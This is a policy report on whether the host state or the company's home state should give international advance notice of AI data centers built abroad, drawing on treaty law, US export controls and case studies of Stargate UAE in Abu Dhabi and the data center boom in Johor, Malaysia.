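# Which state should give notice of an AI data center built abroad: the host or the company's home state

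## Why an AI data center abroad has more than one state behind it

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses specialized chips for training and running artificial intelligence models, along with the power and cooling equipment the chips need. Many are in one country while the company behind them has its headquarters in another. OpenAI's Stargate project has a site in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and companies from several countries run or rent data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor. If governments agreed to tell one another about such projects before the chips were switched on, they would have to decide whether the country where the data center is located or the company's home country must give notice.

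No treaty in force appears to require notice of an AI data center built abroad, so none settles which state should give it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places international proposals for governing computing power "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither report mentions notice of data centers.

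The *host state* is the state where the data center is located. The *home state* is the state where the company responsible for the data center, or that company's ultimate parent, has its headquarters. *Advance notice* is information about a planned facility that other states or an international body receive before the facility operates. A *declaration* is a state's formal statement to other states or an international body of what it has or plans. A *party* is a state bound by the agreement in question, and a *nonparty* is any other state.

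### Why states might want notice, and why companies build abroad

The largest of these sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note that one gigawatt is the whole output of a typical nuclear power plant and that a five-gigawatt cluster would use more power than London does on average. Formal notice may therefore seem unnecessary.

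Outsiders can locate only a small share of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews proposals for international limits on the most advanced AI. These limits would work largely by controlling hardware, so whoever checks them has to know where the hardware is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under supervision through declarations that states make when they join an agreement, with detection used to find the rest. The research group Epoch AI, working from permits, company documents and satellite images, identified the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. It could match 15.7 million of the chips, more than three quarters, to an owning company. Outsiders can therefore often identify the home state of the company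 that owns the chips without being able to identify the state that hosts them.

There is also a case against circulating the information, because an accurate list of sites is also a list of targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens with the March 2026 Iranian drone attack that damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that the 1991 START I treaty on nuclear weapons included a classified agreement for exchanging site coordinates. A state can likewise notify other governments without publishing the locations, though this may not reassure a government at odds with one of the recipients.

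Companies build data centers abroad partly because of obstacles in the United States. A Brookings scoping paper lists grid connections that can take years, environmental reviews, shortages of equipment and skilled labor, and local opposition that has already led to county moratoriums. Other governments offer energy, quick permits and subsidies. Gulf investors also provide capital, which matters to AI developers that depend on private money. Being close to users matters for *inference*, or answering queries, because distance adds delay. It matters much less for training, so a training cluster can go almost anywhere with enough power.

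Speed seems to matter most. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. For a US site worth roughly $10 billion, they estimate that a one-year delay costs about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. They estimate that getting from project approval to first operation takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians, and the UAE figure leaves out the effects of the war with Iran, which in the model's worse scenario drops the country from first place to sixth.

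Based on the same figures, a treaty that required notice at project approval might give other states around two years' warning before a typical American or Emirati facility began to run. They would have far less if notice were required only when the chips were about to arrive, since chips usually come at the end of construction.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available count of how often host and home states differ. The researchers assembled a dataset of 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States. For each of 193 countries, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether the country had any "sovereign compute" projects, such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. When the results were unclear,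 they searched Google and industry databases. They checked every entry in the dataset by hand and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
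|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, anywhere | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese company, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic company (other countries) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but these were larger and made up nearly half of the $360 billion invested. Investment is used here as a stand-in for computing power, which most projects do not publish. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53 percent. That figure appears to include Chinese companies' data centers inside China, which should not count as foreign-operated. Without them, the share calculated from the table is closer to 49 percent.

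They also estimate how much of the world's computing power the US government could legally reach. They take 54 percent as the share on US soil and add 48 percent of the rest, which gives about 76 percent (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The result depends heavily on the first number. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the US share of high-performance AI computing at around 75 percent in 2025. With that figure, and the 56 percent of AI projects that US firms operate, the same calculation gives 89 percent. Both results are rough, but on either one, if only home states had to report, the United States would give most of the world's notices.

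The data have large gaps. More than a third of the investment has no known operator, partly because planned projects often have not named one. Among investment with a known operator, the US share rises to about 75 percent. Chinese projects are probably undercounted, since some governments underreport, especially on supercomputers. Asking about "sovereign" projects may also have led the study to include facilities that governments sponsor or advertise and miss purely commercial ones. Data collection ended before May 2025, when President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The study is still good evidence that the most expensive sites often have different host and home states, though it can't reliably establish exactly how often.

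### Territory, nationality and states outside the agreement

International law gives a state two main grounds for demanding information about a data center. Under the *territorial principle*, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the *nationality principle*, it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues take both principles from a standard American restatement of the law. They observe that discussions of data centers usually invoke the territorial principle and neglect the other.

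Host and home governments can compel different things. A host government controls the site. It can withhold a building permit or a grid connection until the developer files a form, and it can send inspectors. It has more trouble obtaining documents held at a head office overseas, such as a contract showing who will rent the chips. A home government can order its company to produce those documents and punish it at home if it refuses. The United States and China already have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. But a home government's inspectors cannot enter a building in another country without that country's consent, and Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would need to negotiate with host governments over claims based on operators abroad.

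A company's nationality could support a duty to report its data center abroad even where it could not support a right to inspect it. Notice requires information but no physical access, and the company's head office usually has that information.

A treaty duty to give notice would fall on the state, which would need domestic law to make companies disclose the facts. A state without such a law could not use that gap to justify failing to give notice, because Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that sets out the general rules for treaties, bars a party from invoking its internal law as justification for failing to perform. Under Article 29, a treaty binds each party in respect of its entire territory unless a different intention appears. An agreement that required parties to report data centers without specifying where would thus most naturally cover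 those on their own soil. Article 29 allows drafters to include facilities that the parties' companies have elsewhere, but they would be wise to say so in the text.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 adds that an obligation arises only if the parties intend the provision to create one and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. Rights require less, since Article 36 presumes a third state's assent unless it indicates otherwise. The parties could therefore offer a nonparty host the right to receive notices without its express acceptance, but could not require it to send any unless it agreed in writing.

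Under Article 38, the only other way a treaty rule can bind nonparties is by becoming custom. Custom depends on what states generally do and accept as law, and states do not yet have a practice of giving notice of AI data centers. The Convention itself is a better example of a treaty that may bind nonparties through custom. The United States has signed but never ratified it, but LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* suggests that it arguably binds all states because it largely codifies existing custom.

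A treaty binds only the states that join it. If the home state joins and the host does not, the parties can still require the home state to report its company's project. If the host joins and the home state does not, they can require the host to report every AI data center on its territory, including foreign-owned ones. If neither joins, neither has to report the facility, however large it is.

### Which company's home state

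An AI data center often involves several companies. The *owner* holds the site, the *operator* runs the computers, and the *tenant* rents their computing power. Any of them may be a subsidiary of an *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of a chain of ownership. Another firm supplies the chips. For example, a Singaporean firm might own a campus in Malaysia, the local subsidiary of a Japanese group might operate it, and a Chinese AI developer might be the tenant, using American chips. Malaysia would be the host, but Singapore, Japan, China and the United States would each have some claim to be the home state. If an agreement didn't define "home state", each of the four could say that another should give notice.

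The US share of AI investment abroad depends heavily on which companies are counted. In Richardson and colleagues' data, US companies operated 56 percent of AI investment outside the United States, but had some role in 93 percent of it, whether as operator, owner, sponsor or hardware supplier. Every AI project with available information on its chips used American designs. If the chip supplier's state had to report, the United States would have to give notice of nearly every AI data center in the sample.

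US export rules already use more than one of these tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that a license requirement for advanced chips applies to any entity headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The requirement applies wherever the entity operates (see the law-firm note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026), so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia counts as Chinese under this test.

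Under other rules, the nationality of a data center's tenants matters. A January 2026 BIS rule on chip exports to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register, requires license applicants to list remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Macau and Russia. In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. These rules determine who may have chips and don't require anyone to notify other governments, but they show that officials can test for nationality at several points in the chain.

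### What each government learns first, and who might report

The host government usually hears of a project first, because someone must acquire land, apply for permits and request a grid connection before the chips arrive. But the host may not learn much about the AI company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found early planning hard to measure because it is typically nonpublic and developers often contract it out to third parties, so the name on an application may belong to a specialist developer. A grid operator knows how many megawatts the applicant wants but may not know who will rent the machines.

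A home government can learn about a project from corporate filings, which may reveal an investment or a large lease, sometimes before construction. But a filing may give a total for many sites without locating any of them. If the home state also supplies the chips, license applications show their type and quantity and, under the January rule, certain remote users. This information is precise but comes late in the project. When the operator and the chip supplier come from different countries, no single home government has both the filings and the license applications.

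Partial knowledge on each side allows two kinds of error. *Double notification* occurs when two states report the same facility, which other states may then count twice, particularly if one report gives the site's address and the other a company's name. *Missing notification* occurs when no state reports a facility that one of them should have reported, perhaps because each expected the other to do it. An agreement can deal with both through an *allocation rule*, which fixes the state that must report. There are five to choose from:

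- Under a host-only rule, the state where the data center stands gives notice, whoever owns, operates or rents it.
- Under a home-only rule, the state where the responsible company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters gives notice, wherever the facility stands.
- Under a both-states rule, the host and the home state each give notice of the same facility.
- Under a fixed-order rule, the agreement ranks the states, and the duty passes down the list when the state above is a nonparty or fails to report.
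- Under a joint-choice rule, the states concerned agree among themselves on one of them to give notice for all.

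## Abu Dhabi: a campus agreed between two governments

On 15 May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the UAE unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, covering 10 square miles. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, was to build the campus and operate it with several US companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments reserved its computing power for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. Both governments knew a good deal about the project early on because they had negotiated over it, while most others presumably learned of it from the press.

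### The framework and the first gigawatt

The campus came with a government framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Both governments published the text, the U.S. Department of Commerce as *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs in a notice of the same name (2025). The four-paragraph text commits the United States to facilitating technology cooperation, including the launch of a 1-gigawatt data center that meets US security standards. The two governments also agree to ease Emirati investment in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The text does not require either government to report particular facilities to the other or to anyone else.

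The full agreement probably contains more than the four published paragraphs. The White House announced that the UAE had committed to build or finance US data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes a commitment to matching investments as part of the framework itself. The published paragraphs include no such commitment, so either the signed framework contains more text or the commitment is in another document.

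About a week after the unveiling, OpenAI announced the first project on the campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and an agreement "developed in close coordination with the U.S. government".

Permission to export the chips took longer. In October 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) reported that the United States had not yet authorized the advanced chips and that the two governments had not settled the detailed security conditions. The authorization came on 19 November, and the UAE's ambassador in Washington welcomed it that day (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). The working group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, ten months after the unveiling. Five US departments, the White House science office, the UAE government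 and companies took part, according to the State Department text in UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*.

### Which states could be called home

At least three states are connected to Stargate UAE. The roles below come mainly from an Abu Dhabi Media Office statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. Chavez describes the ownership, and UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on Track for 2026 Launch* names the developer.

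| Company | Role | Home state |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Owner, funder and builder | UAE |
| Khazna Data Centers | G42 subsidiary that develops the site | UAE |
| OpenAI | Operator, with Oracle | United States |
| Oracle | Operator, with OpenAI | United States |
| Nvidia | Chip supplier | United States |
| Cisco | Supplier of security and network equipment | United States |
| SoftBank | Partner, with no specific role announced | Japan |
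| US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Intended tenants of the wider campus | United States, possibly others |

If an agreement defined the home state as the owner's state, the UAE would be both host and home, and no other state would have to report. If it used the operator or the chip supplier instead, the home state would be the United States. Japan has the weakest claim to be the home state, since a partner with no announced role may have little to report.

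It's not entirely clear who the operator is. The Media Office named OpenAI and Oracle, and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said at the unveiling that American companies would operate the data centers. According to Chavez, the UAE operates the facilities and US firms operate the core AI systems. Presumably G42 would look after the building, power and cooling while OpenAI and Oracle ran the computers, which would make those two the operators.

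The campus is American-operated, but it remains UAE territory, and the UAE keeps the host's powers over it. None of the published texts puts the site under US law. Saudi Arabia's draft law on data embassies would allow some facilities in that country to be placed under foreign law.

G42 is also unusually close to the host government. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE government should therefore be able to find out nearly everything the owner knows, including much that permit applications don't contain. This makes Abu Dhabi a favorable case for host reporting, but not representative of countries where private foreign developers own the sites.

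### What each government knew, and what became public

The US government knew the planned capacity, the builder and the intended users by May 2025, and export licensing then gave it information about the chips. The Commerce Department said that BIS was discussing requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance continuously, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. By spring 2026 there was another possible source of information. The State Department acknowledged progress on G42's Regulated Technology Environment, its compliance system for controlled technology, in a statement covered by Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 and its US partners were also exploring a "common operating picture", which normally means a shared view of the same data. It is unclear whether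 US officials would see that data.

The Emirati government was better placed to know about land, power and site security, but it may know less about the chips. Under a preliminary deal, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Chavez expected 100,000 of these to go to G42's systems and 400,000 to US firms building in the country. If that split holds, American companies will have first-hand knowledge of four fifths of the chips.

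The public learned the campus's capacity, area, emirate and builder, and the year its first section should start. The Commerce Department's press release and the published framework give neither the exact site nor the number of chips. Still, the unveiling came at least 18 months before the first section was running, more warning than many notification rules would require.

None of this counts as advance notice to other states. The two governments were making a deal with each other and published statements to publicize it. No rule determined what they had to disclose, no government was formally the recipient, and nobody had to issue a correction if the plan changed. In May 2025 the publicity largely served the same purpose as notice, but both presidents wanted attention for the project. Governments are less likely to publicize a smaller site, or bad news about a large one.

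In Chavez's account, the most regular reporting on an Emirati project is between companies. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two signed an assurance agreement on export controls and security, which calls for a joint compliance committee to meet every quarter. The text is secret but appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates. Chavez found that Stargate UAE has no equivalent. Even where such an agreement exists, the information goes to the company, not to its home government.

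### The July 2026 rule

Until July 2026, exporters needed a US license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. BIS applied this requirement to certain groups of countries, and the UAE was in a group for missile technology concerns. A BIS rule that took effect on 10 July, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), removed it from that group. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that this change alone would have ended the general license requirement. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of approved recipients.

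A shipment to the UAE now needs no license if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient) and all the end users are on the list. The list covers UAE government agencies, but not state-owned corporations. It also covers G42 and Core42, a cloud company in the same group, and eight US companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Stargate UAE's owner and both its operators can therefore receive chips without a license. Khazna is not on the list, and BIS gave blanket approval to subsidiaries only for the US companies, so a shipment with Khazna as the final recipient would apparently still need a license.

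Before the rule, an application told BIS who would receive and use the chips, as well as their type and number, and BIS could refuse or attach conditions. Chavez expected licenses for the UAE to require logging, audits and US inspection rights, and to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel. For approved companies, BIS no longer receives those applications in the ordinary case. It still has several other sources:

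- Companies that are not on the list must apply for licenses as before. They include MGX, an Emirati investment company, whose applications BIS intends to review favorably.
- Approved companies still need a license for certain users and purposes, for example if the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.
- Exporters must keep records, and BIS expects no change in the burden of electronic export filings.
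- A company that wants to join the list must ask BIS, and the commerce secretary decides within 30 days.
- BIS has an export control officer in the UAE.

Export filings don't fully replace the applications. They come even later and seem to contain less. BIS estimates that an application takes about half an hour to complete and an export filing about three minutes. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that a government relying on filings would have much less to pass on. BIS expects the rule to reduce applications by only about 50 a year across all types of goods, though a single application can cover a very large order.

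The list also doesn't show where the chips are. BIS approves companies, and its approval doesn't depend on the site. The entries for G42 and Core42 have "reserved" in place of addresses, and the table of US companies has no address column. BIS could not tell from the list whether OpenAI's chips were in one building in Abu Dhabi or in five across the country. The government may have that information from elsewhere, but if the United States had to give notice as a home state, it could not compile the notice from the list.

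The rule might change which state counts as the home state. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the companies have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay approved. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by The Next Web. After such a sale, G42 could have its headquarters in Abu Dhabi and its ultimate parent in the United States, so a "headquarters or ultimate parent" test would identify two home states. An agreement would need to specify which criterion prevails and from what date.

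Investment may also go the other way. Gulf funds have reportedly discussed joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Minority stakes would not change OpenAI's home state under an ultimate-parent test.

### The dispute over the rule

The argument about the UAE's access to chips predates the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the country's chips. Two days before the campus was unveiled, the Commerce Department announced that it was abandoning the rule, according to the timeline in a Senate Banking Committee minority staff report. A cap would have required someone to count the chips entering the country, and that count would also have been useful for notice.

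Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, published in Just Security, that the July rule significantly relaxed export controls and that it's unclear what the United States got in return. Two of the three also worked on the Carnegie study of where companies build data centers. Core42 had already answered earlier critics on 19 July, when its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said that the change would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

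BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's defense partnership with the United States, its support in the war with Iran and its commitment to protecting American technology. BIS also said the UAE had "reaffirmed" its promise to make matching investments. That promise dates from 2025, so the critics seem right that it's hard to count as a new concession. Core42 has a reasonable case too. The Next Web reports that G42 removed Huawei equipment as part of its Microsoft deal and built US-specified monitoring into its data centers in February 2026. The April 2027 deadline also leaves Washington with some leverage.

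Without the detailed conditions, it is difficult to judge whether security has improved. Because of the monitoring, the United States may now know more about how G42 uses its chips than it did in 2025, but hear less in advance about new shipments. Information about new shipments matters more for advance notice, so the rule is a step backward for that purpose.

### How the plan changed, and who would report it

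The war with Iran began in February 2026, and two of the three Amazon data centers hit in March were in the UAE. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops.

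Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was quietly revising the plan. Four of its six anonymous sources said the single campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Two people with knowledge of the deliberations expected the first phase to continue at the original site, with some protection against air attack. They also said officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including military data. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

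All this rests on one news report, though its sources included a US official and a Western diplomat. Later coverage doesn't settle the matter. In late October, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) still described a planned campus that could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The first 200 megawatts had apparently missed an earlier target of the third quarter of 2026. In late October G42 still expected them to operate that year (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026), and a press release of 17 November also had them starting before the end of the year (IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country*, 2026).

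If the UAE had sent other states a formal notice in May 2025, it would have described one site of 10 square miles with 5 gigawatts of capacity. If the revision goes ahead, that notice would be roughly right about the first gigawatt but wrong about the location of the other four. Other governments might then discover a new site in the northern mountains and add its capacity to the original 5 gigawatts. Updates would prevent this if they linked each new site to the original project.

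The UAE would be the natural party to report changes of this kind. Its officials choose the sites, and they know about a relocation before an American company that may never use the new building. Operators such as OpenAI and Oracle know sooner when the computers start running, how many chips are in use and whether another company has taken over part of the capacity. An agreement could require the host to report site changes and the home state to report operational changes. Or it could make one state responsible for every update and require the other to supply the facts. Either way, someone would have to check that the two sets of facts described the same facility.

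The agreement would also have to say when an update is due. If the duty arose only on final approval, other states might have received nothing in September 2026, when Reuters already had the story. If it covered every option under discussion, the host would be reporting bunkers it might never build. A sensible compromise might be to require an update once a government allocates land or a company signs a construction contract, and another if capacity changes substantially or the project misses a starting date.

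Even a well-chosen trigger might not lead to a notice for the mountain sites. A government that puts military data underground to protect it from attack is unlikely to send the coordinates to other states, and would probably seek an exemption. If the same building also housed commercial AI chips, the exemption could keep those chips out of the count.

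## Johor: a host with many foreign operators and tenants

Developers from several countries brought data center projects to Malaysia one at a time, whereas the Abu Dhabi campus came out of a deal between two governments. Many of them chose Johor, the southern state next to Singapore. Johor attracted $35 billion after Singapore put a moratorium on new data centers, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia's data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026). Probably no foreign government knows these projects as well as the United States knows the Abu Dhabi campus, so other states would depend much more on what Malaysia could tell them.

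### Approved projects and running ones

On 4 November 2026, Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's minister of investment, trade and industry, said that the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). The 117 are approved projects, some still under construction, according to *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026). Only 55 were operational in November, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

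The power figures differ even more. The government told Parliament in October that it had approved 12.3 gigawatts of electricity supply for data centers by August and expected their maximum demand to reach 8.39 gigawatts by 2030 (The Star, *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told*, 2026). *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) gives an industry estimate of 1.4 gigawatts, presumably of existing capacity.

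| Power | What the figure seems to measure |
|---|---|
| 23.5 GW | Combined maximum demand of the 117 approved projects |
| 12.3 GW | Electricity supply approved by August 2026 |
| 8.39 GW | Maximum demand expected by 2030 |
| 1.4 GW | Existing capacity |

The first figure is about 17 times the last. If Malaysia declared 23.5 gigawatts without explaining the number, other states might think it hosted nearly five campuses of the size planned for Abu Dhabi, when by the industry figure it has less than a third of one.

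Construction time explains part of the gap, but some operators may also have reserved more electricity than they will use. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may sign for large amounts of power early to lock in the price, even if they later have to pay a penalty. Malaysia now intends to charge operators for capacity they commit to but don't use, according to The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026). That should make power commitments a better, though still not very good, guide to what companies will build.

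Projects may also be canceled because of decisions in the home state. In November President Trump announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centers overseas. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research house, estimates that this could affect about 10 percent of Malaysia's pipeline, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Mustaffa's Shanghai source thought that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might not be built because of separate US restrictions on Chinese access to chips. The American or Chinese company's own government might hear about a cancellation before Malaysia does.

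It is harder to say which countries' companies are behind the projects. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), the government's investment agency, approved RM123.5 billion of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (the Straits Times converts this to $38.9 billion, probably Singapore dollars). Mustaffa also gives MIDA's figures by country, with about RM60 billion from the United States and around RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. These three add up to about RM136 billion, more than the data center and cloud total, so they must include other industries. They show that American, Chinese and Singaporean companies invest heavily in Malaysia, but not how many data centers each country's companies own, operate or rent.

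### What Malaysian authorities learn about a project

MIDA learns about a project when it considers the investment. A developer that wants incentives must commit to energy and water efficiency, and it loses the incentives if it fails to meet those commitments, according to The Star's *Data centres must meet efficiency commitments or lose out on incentives* (2026). The application for electricity gives the authorities a figure for the site's maximum demand. The government will not allow a new data center unless the company can secure enough water without harming household supply, as Saidina (2026) reports in *Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air cukup*.

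Land and planning permission are mainly matters for Malaysia's state governments and local councils. A planning application should give the location, the size of the building and the name of the developer. But the authorities don't always combine their information. In October Johari warned the state governments against overcommitting water and said that projects sometimes won approval without regard to the available supply (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). If Malaysia had to notify other countries, some federal body would first have to collect the files from Johor, the utilities and MIDA.

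From these files Malaysia could probably report the address, the developer and the planned power demand well before a data center opened. It would have more trouble reporting the chips and the customers, because importing AI chips requires no permit and, as Teoh notes, Malaysian regulations do not make data centers disclose their end users.

MIDA apparently keeps track of at least some of the companies that lease space in Malaysia's data centers. In November, according to Tan, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) cited MIDA's records when it said that a particular Indonesian company was neither an operator nor a tenant of a data center in the country. The records don't seem to cover any customers that the tenants may have.

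### The permit for chips that leave

Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit from MITI to export or re-export high-performance US AI chips from Malaysia, or to send them through Malaysia to another country. The Strategic Trade Act 2010 provides the legal basis, according to the ministry's statement in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). In announcing the requirement, MITI invoked the act's catch-all section, which requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice before shipping goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items but that they know or suspect someone will misuse. The deadline depends on when the goods leave, so the notice gives no warning that a data center is about to open.

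Officials also can't use the permits to count the chips installed in Malaysia. They would need to subtract the chips that have left or gone out of use from all those that have arrived, and the permits cover only departures. A company could bring in 10,000 chips, install them in Johor and run them there for their whole working life without applying for a permit. The requirement also applies only to chips of US origin, although this excludes few chips for now because American designs dominate.

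Customs records might fill part of the gap. MITI is checking with the customs department whether certain imported chips later left the country, and it has reminded companies that giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offense. But an import declaration describes a shipment at the border, so someone would still have to match the shipment to a building. Nothing in the ministry's account suggests that Malaysia does this routinely.

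### The law under consideration

On 12 November Johari said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data center operations, including the use of high-performance chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning to build would have to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) they were bringing in. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, citing the newspaper Malay Mail, reports that operators would also have to disclose their power consumption. Malaysia appears not to have published a draft as of early December, so the proposal could change.

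With such a law, Malaysia could give other states a fairly complete notice of a new building and its chips. But Johari's outline refers to companies that are planning to build, and it's unclear whether the 55 data centers already running would have to supply the same facts. Developers may also be unable to give a chip count when they apply, because many build first and find customers later, and a customer may bring its own chips, as Speedmatrix did. The law would then need to require a second report when the chips arrive.

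The outline doesn't mention the companies that rent computing power. If the final text leaves them out, Malaysia will know how many chips a data center has and who runs them, but not necessarily who uses them. The Speedmatrix case, which was in the news when Johari spoke, is mostly about who uses the chips.

### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed International is a cloud computing company based in Singapore, with a wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

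According to Tan, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data center in Johor. The data center belongs to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. If the report is right, a Malaysian company owned the site, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Singaporean company ran the chips, a Chinese company used them and an American company had supplied them.

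Speedmatrix also leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, a Singapore-based developer, according to anonymous Bloomberg sources cited in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). DayOne is itself a large owner, with RM30 billion of financing for its Johor sites (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). Malaysiakini describes Speedmatrix as registered in Singapore, but Tan, using Malaysian company filings, describes it as a Malaysian subsidiary with a Singaporean parent. The filings are better evidence, but a government that relied on the press could easily have assigned Speedmatrix to the wrong country.

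The first of two separate allegations is that chips went on to China. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed helped get around export controls, and Singapore is investigating as well. In late November the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, which bars them from acquiring AI chips and other sensitive technology without a US license. Mustaffa reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies listed under Malaysia were involved in diverting advanced hardware. The listing is a judgment about risk and does not establish that any chips left Malaysia. Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its obligations under US law extremely seriously.

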